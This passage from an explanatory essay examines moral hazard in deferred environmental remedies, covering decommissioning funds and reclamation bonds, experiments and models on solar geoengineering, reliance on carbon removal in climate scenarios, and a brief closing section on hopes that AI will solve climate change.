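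Sweden is further behind. Its waste company, SKB, chose a site at Forsmark in 2009. In 2018 a court advised the government to withhold approval until SKB answered doubts about whether the copper canisters would corrode, and SKB supplied more evidence. The host municipality voted in favour in 2020, the government approved the project in 2022, and work at the site began in January 2025. SKB hopes to start disposal in the late 2030s. The dispute over copper shows that some of the technical questions were real, even in a country that had largely solved the political ones.

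### Setting money aside

The usual safeguard for a promised clean-up is to make the operator set money aside in advance. American reactor owners must build up a trust fund for decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and removing the contamination. The NRC uses a formula to set the minimum. In 2012 GAO compared the formula with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors. For five of them, the formula covered only 57–76% of the estimated cost. In Britain, the estimated cost of decommissioning one generation of reactors almost doubled between 2005 and 2021, and the government had to add £5.1 billion to their decommissioning fund in 2020.

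Mining and oil companies more often post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that the regulator can use if the company fails to clean up. In principle, a bond limits moral hazard the way an insurance deductible does, and it gives even a company that is about to close a reason to plug its wells.

In practice, the bonds are often far too small. GAO reported in 2019 that the bonds for oil and gas wells on American federal land averaged $2,122 per well, while plugging a well and restoring the site cost between about $20,000 and $145,000. Even at the low end of that range, about 84% of the bonds it could match to wells would not have covered the work. Regulators had not raised the minimum amounts since the 1950s and 1960s. (They did so in 2024.)

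Some states let large coal companies "self-bond", or promise to pay without setting anything aside. Three of the biggest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in outstanding self-bonds. They later replaced most of these with outside guarantees, so the public avoided the worst outcome. But a self-bond is worth least when a company is failing, which is when the regulator needs it.

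Bonds can change behaviour when regulators enforce them. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds. About 5% of producers left the market immediately, mainly small firms that tended to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply, while the largest producers, which accounted for most output, produced as much as before.

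Money does not guarantee a remedy, however. For three decades American power companies paid the government a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a repository. In 2013 a court ordered the government to stop charging them because it no longer had a credible plan. The fund holds more than $40 billion, which the Energy Department cannot spend without Congress's approval. Vermont Yankee, whose crowded pool helped start the 1979 case, closed in 2014. A contractor has been taking the plant apart with money from the plant's trust fund, but the spent fuel is still there, in casks beside the Connecticut River.

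## Solar geoengineering and the moral hazard argument

American regulators licensed reactors for decades expecting that a waste repository would be built, but nobody measured whether that expectation made anyone less careful. Researchers have tried to measure such an effect for solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Nobody has yet used solar geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate. Critics fear that the prospect alone will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and many object even to research for that reason.

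### How it would cool the planet

The method with the most support is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, or another substance that forms reflective particles, high in the stratosphere. Volcanoes have shown that this works. According to *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026), the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years. A given amount of sulphur cools the planet far more in the stratosphere, where sulphate lasts one to two years, than in the lower atmosphere, where sulphate from a chimney lasts only days.

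Solar geoengineering would also be cheap. Hartzmark and Shue cite estimates of a few billion dollars a year for an early programme and $10–20 billion at full scale, against roughly $1 trillion a year for moving the world off fossil fuels. A single country could afford it, so the country that wants the most cooling could set the temperature for everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem.

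The particles might also change rainfall, damage the ozone layer and affect plant growth. They wouldn't remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the sea would keep absorbing some of it and becoming more acidic, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells.

Solar geoengineering is therefore masking, with the usual danger on a planetary scale. Suppose carbon dioxide reached 800 parts per million (ppm), compared with about 427 today. Under the simple formula that Hartzmark and Shue use, the world would be about 3.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. A programme that held warming at 2°C would hide the other 1.5°C. If it stopped, the particles would be gone within a year or two, and much of the hidden warming would return far faster than it would have built up without the programme, which is known as termination shock. Cleaner ship fuel has already exposed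 a little hidden warming in the same way.

Spraying could stop because of war, sanctions, harmful side effects or a public backlash after a flood that people blamed on the programme. A short interruption would do little harm, and governments would have strong reasons to restart. The danger is a long interruption after decades of rising emissions.

### Who might cut less, and why

"Moral hazard" is a loose term for the worry that solar geoengineering could weaken efforts to cut emissions. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) recounts how the legal scholar Albert Lin compared geoengineering research to an insurance policy, with the government as the insurer and the public as the insured. But no insurer would compensate the public for a hotter world. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a brief based largely on an article by the economists Gernot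 Wagner and Christine Merk, calls the term a misnomer for "crowding out", in which one remedy displaces another. Duncan McLaren prefers "mitigation deterrence", and the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds has written of "risk compensation". People who share the worry often differ over who would be to blame.

People who hear about solar geoengineering might stop caring about emissions. If they did so because they thought the problem was solved, they would be mistaken, since the oceans would keep acidifying and someone would have to keep spraying. But caring somewhat less can be reasonable, just as it is sensible to fear a disease less when a treatment makes it less dangerous.

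Governments are also tempted to delay emission cuts because today's voters pay for them and later generations get most of the benefit. A government could sincerely plan to use geoengineering briefly, while it cut emissions, and then postpone the cuts every year. Wagner and Weitzman described crowding out as a "lack of self-control", which fits this case well. The government ends up with a policy it never intended, so it has failed by its own standards. A government that knowingly leaves the cost to its successors has not failed in this way, but it has treated them unfairly.

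Fossil fuel companies could gain from promoting solar geoengineering without being confused about it themselves. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, compares their position with that of Purdue Pharma, which in 1998 sent more than 15,000 doctors a video promoting its opioid painkillers. In the video, a construction worker said the medication let him get back to work. The longer such a patient puts off treating the injury, the worse it becomes and the more of the drug he needs. A coal company would benefit in a similar way if the world masked warming and put off dealing with its cause, but the people it persuaded would be making a mistake.

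An impartial planner who set emissions for the whole world might also cut them less, but for a better reason. Hartzmark and Shue estimate that in a world at 600 ppm without geoengineering, each extra tonne of carbon dioxide would do about $121 of harm. If spraying could never fail, the figure would be about $33. A cut that costs $80 a tonne would be worth making in the first case but not the second. Dropping it would be a reasonable substitution, like closing a quarantine hospital after a successful vaccination campaign, provided that the spraying works and lasts, and that the planner takes into account the people who will have to keep it going.

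Supporters of research usually deny that they want any substitution. The US National Academies stated in 2021 that solar geoengineering "is not a substitute for mitigation", meaning emissions cuts. Clark points out that this can mean either that the world should emit no more than is optimal once geoengineering is available, or that it should emit no more than it should have without geoengineering. Economic models that include the technology satisfy only the first, weaker condition, because the optimal cuts in these models are slower than they would be without it. Using a 2018 model by Garth Heutel and colleagues, Clark calculates that the slower cuts would add roughly 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, or about 15 years' worth at today's rate.

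Many supporters say that solar geoengineering would help the world's poorest people, who suffer most from heat. This argument leads to the same conclusion as the one about minimising total cost. If the effects of solar geoengineering could be controlled, a slower move away from fossil fuels might help the poorest people too, since poor countries need a lot of steel, concrete and shipping, which are still carbon-intensive. Anyone who uses this argument to support spraying has to explain why it doesn't also support emitting more.

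Clark, who receives research funding from Harvard's solar geoengineering project, objects to using the technology as a reason to cut emissions more slowly, though not to the technology itself. Later generations would have to keep spraying until they had removed the extra carbon dioxide from the air, or face termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if they stopped. This is a strong objection to calculations that ignore that burden, but a weaker one to calculations that include it. Clark's suggestion that modellers should leave solar geoengineering out when they look for the best climate policy seems wrong, because governments would be tempted to delay whether or not economists included the technology in their models.

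### Adverts, donations and petitions

Most experiments have tested whether ordinary people worry less about climate change when they learn about solar geoengineering. In the largest, Merk and Wagner (2024) ran Facebook adverts for a big American environmental group (*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*). About 340,000 people saw one advert each, in three rounds in 2018 and 2019. The researchers counted how many "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

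In the 2018 round, some adverts asked whether clean technology could help address climate change, and others asked the same about solar geoengineering. About 1.9% of the people who saw an advert liked the page, and mentioning solar geoengineering did not significantly change that share in any of the four audiences tested.

Among users interested in the environment, there was one exception, an aggressive advert that called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action". Liberals liked it less often than a version that attacked the oil industry without mentioning geoengineering (by 0.74 percentage points), while conservatives liked it more often (by 0.61). Even this difference came mostly from how the two groups reacted to the version that didn't mention geoengineering.

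The newsletter results are harder to reconcile with the paper's title. One advert asked people to support work on cutting emissions. Another described solar geoengineering but warned readers not to let it distract them from emission cuts. A third presented it as a way to limit climate change without those cuts and asked people to support exploring it.

| Newsletter sign-ups | Emission cuts only | Geoengineering as a distraction | Geoengineering instead of cuts |
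|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.06% | 0.89% | 1.25% |
| Moderates | 1.34% | 0.86% | 0.90% |
| Conservatives | 0.75% | 0.51% | 0.65% |

Mentioning geoengineering cut sign-ups among liberals by around half. The drop among moderates was smaller and less certain, and the one among conservatives could easily be chance. Merk and Wagner accept that mentioning geoengineering crowded out engagement here. However, people were not especially drawn to the advert that offered a way to avoid emission cuts, and they should have been if they were looking for an excuse. The geoengineering adverts were also longer and described something unfamiliar, which may have been enough to put people off. When the researchers used the same messages to ask for likes, most of the differences disappeared, and moderates were more likely to respond to the warning about distraction than to the plain advert.

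The study therefore gives little support to the idea that hearing about geoengineering makes people complacent, though "little effect" describes the results for likes better than those for sign-ups. A Harvard solar geoengineering programme that Wagner co-directed partly funded the study, which is a reason to check the table as well as the abstract.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran a smaller experiment with better measures. They told 2,284 Americans only that the study was about current topics, so that people with strong views on climate change would not be more likely to join. Everyone read short texts on abortion and gene editing, and a third on either solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism. Comparing the geoengineering group with the emission-cuts group separates the effect of geoengineering from the effect of being reminded about the climate.

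Participants earned a little money by answering questions about the texts and could donate it to climate charities. They could also click on links to climate petitions, and they reported whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to reduce their own emissions. Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on what they did or said. Because a study can miss an effect by being too small, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect big enough to matter. These tests supported the conclusion that there was no large effect. The sums were well under a dollar, so the results are better evidence of people's attitudes than of their willingness to make sacrifices.

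Smaller studies disagree. In 2016, Merk and two colleagues found that Germans who read about solar geoengineering became more willing to pay for emission cuts. In 2019, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found lower support for cuts among Americans who had read about the topic, though the size of the drop depended on how the text described geoengineering. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025), a survey experiment with 2,509 Americans, found no average effect on support for cuts, and possibly an increase among people who had been less supportive to begin with. The evidence as a whole suggests that a balanced description of geoengineering does not reduce Americans' support for emission cuts, but that a promotional one might.

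### Games with a cheap remedy

Unlike liking a page, climate policy costs money and depends on what others do, so some economists have used games in which players lose real money if their group fails to prevent a simulated disaster.

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, put 120 students into groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, a student received 100 tokens and chose how many to spend on protecting the group. From the sixth round, students in half of the sessions could also use a free cooling technology after making that choice. The highest level of cooling any student chose applied to everyone in the group. Students differed in how much cooling suited them, so one could impose too much on the others.

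Spending began at about 48 tokens in both kinds of session and then fell, as it usually does in such games. But it fell less where the technology was available, to an average of 41 tokens instead of 33. Groups ended up with about 25% more cooling than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most. Players probably spent the extra tokens to protect themselves from that person, since less remaining warming meant less reason for anyone to overdo the cooling.

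Three of the same economists, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), then made the technology risky in a game they describe in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*. Groups of four began with 200 tokens between them, and every token given to the group protected 1% of what each player had left. Any player could then use a free technology that would either save or destroy everything. All players knew the odds in advance.

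Purely self-interested players should respond to those odds. With 50 tokens each and no technology, each player should in theory give 10. Each then has 40 left, and the group's 40 contributed tokens protect 40% of that, or 16. If the technology works half the time, a player who gives nothing and gambles can expect 25, so nobody should contribute. If it works only 30% of the time, a player who gambles can expect only 15, so players should contribute as much as they would without it.

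Real players contributed more when the technology was available, except when it worked 90% of the time, in which case contributions did not rise significantly. This is the opposite of what the moral hazard argument predicts, and it suggests that people tried to avoid a gamble they disliked. The technology therefore encouraged contributions least when it was most reliable.

In another game, the fear of moral hazard did more damage than moral hazard itself. Four "citizens" each received a dollar to spend on preventing a disaster, and a fifth player, the "policymaker", could use a free geoengineering technology that would either solve the problem completely or do nothing (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024, *Climate Games*). The policymaker should always have used the technology because it had no possible downside. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering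 game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) reports that citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used it. But policymakers expected citizens to contribute less, so they withheld a remedy that would have left everyone better off.

The researchers deliberately made the technology harmless so that moral hazard would be as likely as possible to appear. This makes the citizens' behaviour more impressive. It also makes the policymakers' mistake less relevant to the real decision, because a real policymaker could have good reasons to hold back.

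### Firms and governments

None of these experiments tested a firm or a government. The "policymakers" in the game were people recruited online, who had no donors, voters or oil industry to think about. The adverts and texts gave people a few sentences about an unfamiliar idea, and researchers measured what they did straight afterwards. An industry campaign could last for decades and would be one-sided, and the industry would most need to persuade a few hundred legislators and officials.

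The right experiment would give some governments a working cooling programme and compare their emissions with those of governments without one. Researchers could not run it even with unlimited money. Wagner admits the problem, telling Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want" (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024). The brief based on his work with Merk predicts that vested interests will "surely exploit" the technology as a reason to do too little about emissions.

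What those interests stand to gain is easier to estimate. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, the expectation of future geoengineering alone makes fossil fuel companies worth 6.5% more today. They suggest that this may help explain why these companies' shares are valuable and why carbon taxes are low. The explanation for low carbon taxes is not very convincing, because these taxes were low or absent long before most politicians had heard of solar geoengineering. But a gain of the size in the model would give the industry a clear motive to promote the idea.

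### When the masking might fail

A put option is a financial contract that limits how much its owner can lose if prices fall. Hartzmark and Shue call geoengineering a put option because it would limit how much the world could lose to heat. Their model includes the possibility that this protection disappears when the world most depends on it.

In the model, a country suffering from extreme heat starts spraying, or threatens to, when warming reaches 2°C, at about 512 ppm. The spraying then offsets all further warming. A planner taxes carbon everywhere at the social cost of carbon, which is the total present and future harm from one more tonne. If nothing can stop the spraying, extra carbon causes no extra heat, so the $33 price at 600 ppm reflects only ocean acidification and other damage that cooling can't mask.

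The full version adds a 0.5% chance each year that the programme ends for good, or about a 39% chance over a century. Ending it brings back the hidden warming and also permanently reduces the world's productivity, by about 1% at 600 ppm, 5% at 700 and 12.5% at 800. While the hidden warming is small, doubling it makes the productivity loss more than five times as large.

An extra tonne of carbon dioxide now adds to the damage that the world would suffer if the spraying stopped. When spraying begins, little warming is hidden and the carbon price is still 45% lower than it would be without geoengineering. The price then rises, and beyond about 665 ppm it is higher than it would be without the technology. So the planner should cut emissions less at first and more later.

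A planner can follow that schedule, but an elected government might accept the lower carbon price in the early decades and then refuse to raise it once the hidden warming had become dangerous. Fossil fuel companies would be worth 59% more at the start of spraying than in a world without it, so they would have plenty of money to lobby against the increase.

Ending reliance on the technology would also be hard. At 650 ppm, the world in the model has a 47% chance of lowering carbon dioxide enough to stop the spraying before something else ends it. Even if cheap fusion power and cheap carbon removal were already available, the chance would rise only to 64%, because removing the accumulated gas takes decades.

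Despite all this, Hartzmark and Shue find that people are slightly better off with geoengineering than without it, by 0.015% of consumption as seen from today. The gain is so small partly because a breakthrough in energy or carbon removal often arrives before spraying starts. If they assume that a programme lasts only 25 years on average and that stopping does more damage at moderate levels of carbon dioxide, people are slightly worse off, by 0.006%. Of the rules they tried, starting immediately and preventing all further warming would be best.

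That last result is not good advice. The model leaves out any harm the particles do while the programme is running, and it treats humanity as a single household, so a failed monsoon in one country can't count against cooler summers in another. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that they assumed the size of the termination loss. They also discount future welfare by 2% a year, so a loss a century from now counts about one-seventh as much as the same loss today. Clark's complaint about later generations applies fully to that choice. The model is most useful for its reasoning about the carbon price, which does not depend on the exact figures. Masking lowers the apparent cost of further emissions, but the risk that masking will stop raises it again.

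### Whether to withhold a remedy

Some supporters of research reply that the prospect of solar geoengineering will frighten people into cutting emissions. Someone who hears that serious scientists are considering spraying chemicals to block sunlight could conclude that climate change must be very bad. The German study and the games by Cherry and colleagues support this. But governments shouldn't count on it, because fear of a new technology tends to fade as people get used to it, and in the game with known odds, the prospect of geoengineering did not significantly raise contributions when the technology was reliable. If research shows that spraying is fairly safe, people may well lose the fear that was supposed to make them cut emissions.

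A better reply is that withholding a remedy also does harm. Doctors do not generally refuse painkillers to patients with bad backs because some of them might go on lifting heavy boxes. At a wet-bulb temperature (which combines heat and humidity) of around 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade can eventually die, and parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf have already come close to that. If spraying could prevent many such deaths, forbidding it for fear that rich countries would put less effort into cutting emissions would make the people at risk suffer for other people's lack of discipline.

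Moral hazard would justify withholding solar geoengineering only if the lost emission cuts did more harm than the cooling prevented. Nobody has shown this. The experiments give no reason to expect it from the public, but they can't rule it out for governments, where losing even a few years of cuts would add a great deal of carbon dioxide that later generations would have to remove or offset with more cooling. The argument therefore supports conditions on any use of solar geoengineering, such as binding emission limits that do not loosen when spraying starts, but not a ban on research into whether it works. Hartzmark and Shue add that opponents also have a reason to want research, since a country desperate enough to spray alone will stop only if someone can show that spraying would hurt it more than the heat.

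Several governments and official bodies have nonetheless moved towards bans. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit experiments. Hartzmark and Shue note that an advisory committee to the UN Human Rights Council recommended banning development of the technology later that year, and that Germany's environment agency called in 2025 for an international agreement not to use it. Tennessee and Florida have outlawed it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency instead committed about £57 million in 2025 to research that includes small outdoor tests. Harvard researchers had abandoned a planned outdoor experiment the year before. Private companies have been less hesitant. Andrews and colleagues describe how Make Sunsets carried out an unauthorised release in 2022, too small to affect the climate, and began selling "cooling credits" to pay for bigger ones. Stardust, an Israeli-American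 company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles. As of November 2026 nobody was using the technology to cool the planet, but some investors stood to profit if governments decided to use it.

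## Carbon removal promised in climate plans

Unlike solar geoengineering, carbon removal would deal with the cause of warming by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. People already remove some by planting trees, but many climate plans also count on methods that hardly exist yet to remove today's emissions decades from now.

These plans have relied most on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. A power station burns them, captures the carbon dioxide from its chimney and pumps it deep underground. If new plants grow in their place, the air ends up with less carbon dioxide than before. Another method, direct air capture, uses machines and chemicals to filter the gas out of ordinary air.

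### From paper mills to official scenarios

In April 2001 Kenneth Möllersten, a Swedish doctoral student, told a conference in Cambridge how paper mills might earn carbon credits by burying the carbon dioxide from wood. Michael Obersteiner, a scientist at a research institute in Austria, was in the audience. According to Carbon Brief's *Timeline*, they and several colleagues published the idea, now called bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in *Science* that September. They meant it as a backup that governments would prepare in case the climate responded worse than expected, while planning to meet an ambitious target without it.

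Climate modellers use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate to find the cheapest way of meeting a target. Around 2005 they began to include bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which let the models reach lower targets. In 2007, experts met to choose scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The two lowest candidates came from the same Dutch model, and the experts picked the lower one, which relied on carbon removal. Other teams then tried to reproduce it. *Ethics of negative emissions* reports that about 87% of the IPCC's scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C, and all of those for 1.5°C, came to include removal.

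Obersteiner told Carbon Brief that the concept was "unfortunately misused". His complaint is fair, because a plan that uses its backstop from the start has nothing in reserve if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

### Why a model emits now and removes later

Modellers usually give the model a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit by 2100 without global temperature exceeding a given level. If only the total matters, a tonne emitted today and removed in 50 years counts the same as a tonne never emitted. The model therefore selects whichever is cheaper, cutting a tonne now or removing it later.

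Discounting makes the later option look cheap. At 5% a year, $8.72 invested today would grow to $100 in 50 years, so the model counts $100 of removal in 50 years as a cost of $8.72 today:

$100 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $8.72

If cutting the tonne now would cost $30, the model allows the emission and schedules the removal. It does the same for other tonnes until it runs out of removal capacity or reaches cuts that cost less than removal. At a discount rate of 2%, the same removal would cost about $37 in today's money, so the model would make the $30 cut instead.

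This would be reasonable if someone invested the $8.72 and left the proceeds to whoever had to remove the carbon dioxide, but nobody does. American reactor owners at least had to pay into a fund for the repository that never opened, whereas most companies that emit carbon dioxide pay nothing towards removing it.

Modellers also generally assume that the technology will work at the expected price. Planning twice as much removal would be a poor safeguard, because if the technology fails, it may fail for every tonne.

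Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, measured the effect of discounting in a full-scale model. Such models typically use a rate of 5–6%. With a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, lowering the rate from 5% to 2% reduced the overshoot of the budget from 46% to 16%, which meant about 300 billion tonnes less net removal. The lower rate raised today's carbon price from $21 to $55 a tonne, but reduced the price in 2100 from $1,093 to $289. The higher rate thus shifted much of the cost to later generations, who had no say in choosing the rate.

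The lower rate also delayed net zero, when removals balance remaining emissions, from 2072 to 2079. Larger cuts at the start left less to make up for later, so an early net-zero date does not prove that a plan is cautious.

Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, found that the amount of net removal in two models depended largely on how the target was written into them. If a limit applies only in 2100, rather than every year, a model can exceed it for decades before coming back under it.

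### An unjust gamble

In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), the climate scientists Anderson and Peters warned that few policymakers understood how much carbon removal the scenarios assumed. In many of the 76 scenarios they examined, the assumed removal was comparable to the entire remaining carbon budget. Growing enough plants for BECCS would typically take one to two times as much land as the area of India, and only one large demonstration facility existed at the time.

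Anderson and Peters called this reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If removal worked as well as the models assumed, delaying emissions cuts would probably cause only a small, temporary overshoot. If it failed, the carbon dioxide would already be in the air, and the world could be heading for about 4°C of warming. The people who would suffer most live in poor places that emitted little. They supported research into removal, but wanted governments to plan their cuts as if it would not work at scale.

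Critics replied in *Science* that this language would sideline options that might help. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to The trouble with negative emissions*, they compared such options to a life preserver, which is worth throwing even if it may not save the person in the water. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was like letting someone jump into a torrent because a rescue device might be invented. The first comparison fits the carbon dioxide already in the air, and the second fits future emissions, which people can still choose to avoid.

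### How much removal could displace

Coal plants had already benefited from a similar promise. Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020) reports that, for years, new plants won approval on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready", meaning that their owners could add the equipment later.

*Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) estimates how much extra carbon dioxide could be in the air by 2100 if such promises went badly wrong. Removal that replaces emission cuts and then fails to arrive accounts for part of the total, equivalent to about 180–840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In one study of the European Union's path to 2050, almost 90% of the removal from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) replaced emission cuts. Adding BECCS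 shrank the planned cut in industry from 78% to 65% and in buildings from 87% to 36%, so if BECCS never arrived, Europe would be left with decades' worth of badly insulated houses.

Removal can also cause new emissions, which McLaren estimates at 90–490 billion tonnes. For example, oil companies inject captured carbon dioxide into old fields to force out more oil. They store about 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each extra barrel, but producing and burning that barrel releases roughly 430–570 kilograms.

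The largest part, 670–1,090 billion tonnes, comes from what McLaren calls imagined offsets. Suppose volunteers plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys the carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes in return. Together they would emit 400 tonnes, four times what the trees should absorb.

The total is about 1,360–2,000 billion tonnes, or 35–50 years of emissions at today's rate, and could add as much as 1.4°C of warming. McLaren presents this as a plausible worst case. The figure for imagined offsets is the weakest because it rests on the assumption that people would abandon every remaining cut costing more than $100 a tonne. The European study does not depend on this assumption because its model replaced cuts with removal to save money.

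### What would not reverse

The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists expect the world to pass 1.5°C within about a decade, so Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes the lower goal as reachable only "from above". In this scenario, called overshoot, the world exceeds the limit and later uses carbon removal to bring the temperature back down.

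In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable a return to 1.5°C would be. They ran 2,237 versions of a simple climate model on one emissions path, which reached net zero around 2060 and had a median peak close to 1.5°C. In the middle half of the runs, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 took between zero and 400 billion tonnes of net removal. Even a government that carried out its plan perfectly could need a large amount of removal if the climate warmed more than expected.

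Some damage would remain even if the temperature did come down:

- **Sea level.** Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly to heat. Each century spent above 1.5°C would add about 40 centimetres to sea level by 2300, on top of roughly 80 centimetres without any overshoot. The worst outcomes are about three times higher.
- **Frozen ground and peat.** As they thaw or warm, they release carbon dioxide and methane. The extra warming by 2300 would be small, about 0.02°C per century of overshoot.
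- **Living things.** Species that died out would not return. People would die in heatwaves, and lost schooling and income could hold back the next generation in poor countries.

Regional climates might not return to their earlier state either. In the simulations, changes in Atlantic currents left parts of Europe with a different climate for a century or more, even after the global temperature had stabilised. Similarly, Sudbury's lakes recovered unevenly because acid had already changed the soil around them.

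A possible decline in temperature is also of little use to planners designing a sea wall today, because they have to build for the peak temperature unless they look at least 50 years ahead.

Removing carbon after an overshoot is still much better than overshoot alone, but it does not lead to the same outcome as cutting emissions earlier. Lowering the temperature slowly, by 0.03–0.04°C per decade, would avoid about 40 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300, compared with holding it at its peak.

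### Tonnes promised and tonnes removed

People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 5% of emissions, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026). Almost all of this comes from forests and other long-established uses of land. New methods, including bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) and direct air capture, remove about 2 million tonnes, a thousandth of the total.

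The most ambitious scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C assume new methods will remove 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030. Capacity would have to double every year to reach that, but it has been growing by about 40% a year. Existing projects and those under construction would remove only 8.4 million tonnes a year by 2030, and developers have recently built 20% of the capacity they planned. For all methods, the scenarios assume 8.75 billion tonnes a year in 2050, while countries have pledged 3.6 billion.

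Growth of 40% a year would be enough to remove billions of tonnes by 2050 if it lasted, and solar power has grown at a similar pace for two decades. But solar panels produce electricity that people want to buy, while most new removal methods depend on voluntary purchases of removal credits. Microsoft has bought 82% of those credits, and Edwards and colleagues cite recent changes in the pace of its buying as an example of how fragile demand is.

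The Mammoth plant in Iceland shows how far a single project can fall short of its planned capture. The Swiss company Climeworks opened it in May 2024, with a design capacity of about 36,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air. IceNews' *Iceland sees the launch of world’s largest carbon removal factory* (2024) called it the biggest of its kind. A year later, the Icelandic newspaper Heimildin reported that the plant had captured only about 105 tonnes in its first ten months. By September 2026, two of its collector containers were running as planned and costs had halved, according to Jendrischik (2026), in *Climeworks Mammoth*. The full design has 72 containers, so this progress would amount to only about 1,000 tonnes a year if each captured an equal share.

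Carbon dioxide should be easier to capture at a factory than from ordinary air, because it is far more concentrated there. But a cement works in Brevik, Norway, the first to capture it at full scale, barely reduced its emissions in the first year, according to ntv's *CCS-Prestigeprojekt in Norwegen mit enttäuschender Klimabilanz* (2026).

### Separate targets for cuts and removals

Governments still need carbon removal. Some emissions, such as those from aircraft and livestock, are very hard to eliminate, and warming continues until removals balance the rest. Every scenario that reaches net zero uses additional removal. But Edwards and colleagues find that emissions cuts provide at least 80% of the mitigation in the cheapest scenarios that meet the Paris goals. In *Assessing Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies Through Transitional Justice*, Fulvi and Mintz-Woo (2025) see a strong case for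 removal as part of a just transition, and argue that treating it as a moral hazard is unhelpful.

Modellers can also reply that a scenario is not a policy. McLaren accepts that modellers generally treat their models as "experimental sandpits", but says policymakers treat them as "truth machines". Governments have acted on the results. Bloomberg's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it* (2025) reports that most countries that had filed plans with net zero goals were relying on carbon removal to reach those goals.

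McLaren would prefer separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal. A country that emits 100 million tonnes a year could promise net zero by cutting 90 million and removing 10 million, or by cutting 60 million and removing 40 million. If only a quarter of the promised removal happens, the first plan leaves net emissions of 7.5 million tonnes a year and the second leaves 30 million. A separate target of 90 million tonnes of cuts would rule out the second plan. Sweden's goal for 2045 is similar. It requires cutting domestic emissions by at least 85% from 1990 levels and lets other measures, including removal, cover only the rest.

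Even with separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal, a government can set a weak target for cuts because it expects plenty of removal. Industries also have a reason to call their emissions unavoidable. An independent reviewer would have to review such claims as cleaner ways of making steel and cement became available.

### How far to rely on each

Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that faster emissions cuts should come first, with adaptation to deal with the harm they cannot prevent. Governments should reserve carbon removal for the emissions that are hardest to cut and for carbon dioxide already in the air. They should avoid solar geoengineering or, if they have no alternative, use it as little as possible.

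The ranking makes sense for carbon removal because the supply is likely to be limited. Schleussner and colleagues want several hundred billion tonnes of capacity available in case warming is worse than expected, and think this might just be possible without exceeding environmental limits. Using it to offset avoidable emissions would leave little for an emergency. Keeping it in reserve is close to what Obersteiner proposed in 2001.

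Peeters also argues that many arguments for relying on later remedies are inconsistent. They assume that emission cuts will fail and the remedies will succeed, but in Peeters's view the political obstacles that have slowed the cuts would slow the remedies too. A defender could answer that removal threatens fewer powerful industries. That makes it easier to promise, but someone still has to pay to bury billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide each year, and voters in 2070 may be no more willing to pay than voters are today.

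## AI as a remedy for climate change and pollution

Some technology leaders hope that AI will solve the climate problem, but unlike with carbon removal, nobody can yet specify how it would work. Meanwhile, the data centres that run AI are adding to emissions.

### Schmidt's bet

In October 2024 someone asked Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, whether the world could meet AI's growing demand for energy without missing its conservation targets. According to TechSpot, he replied that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". He expected AI's energy needs to far exceed whatever conservation could save, and said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

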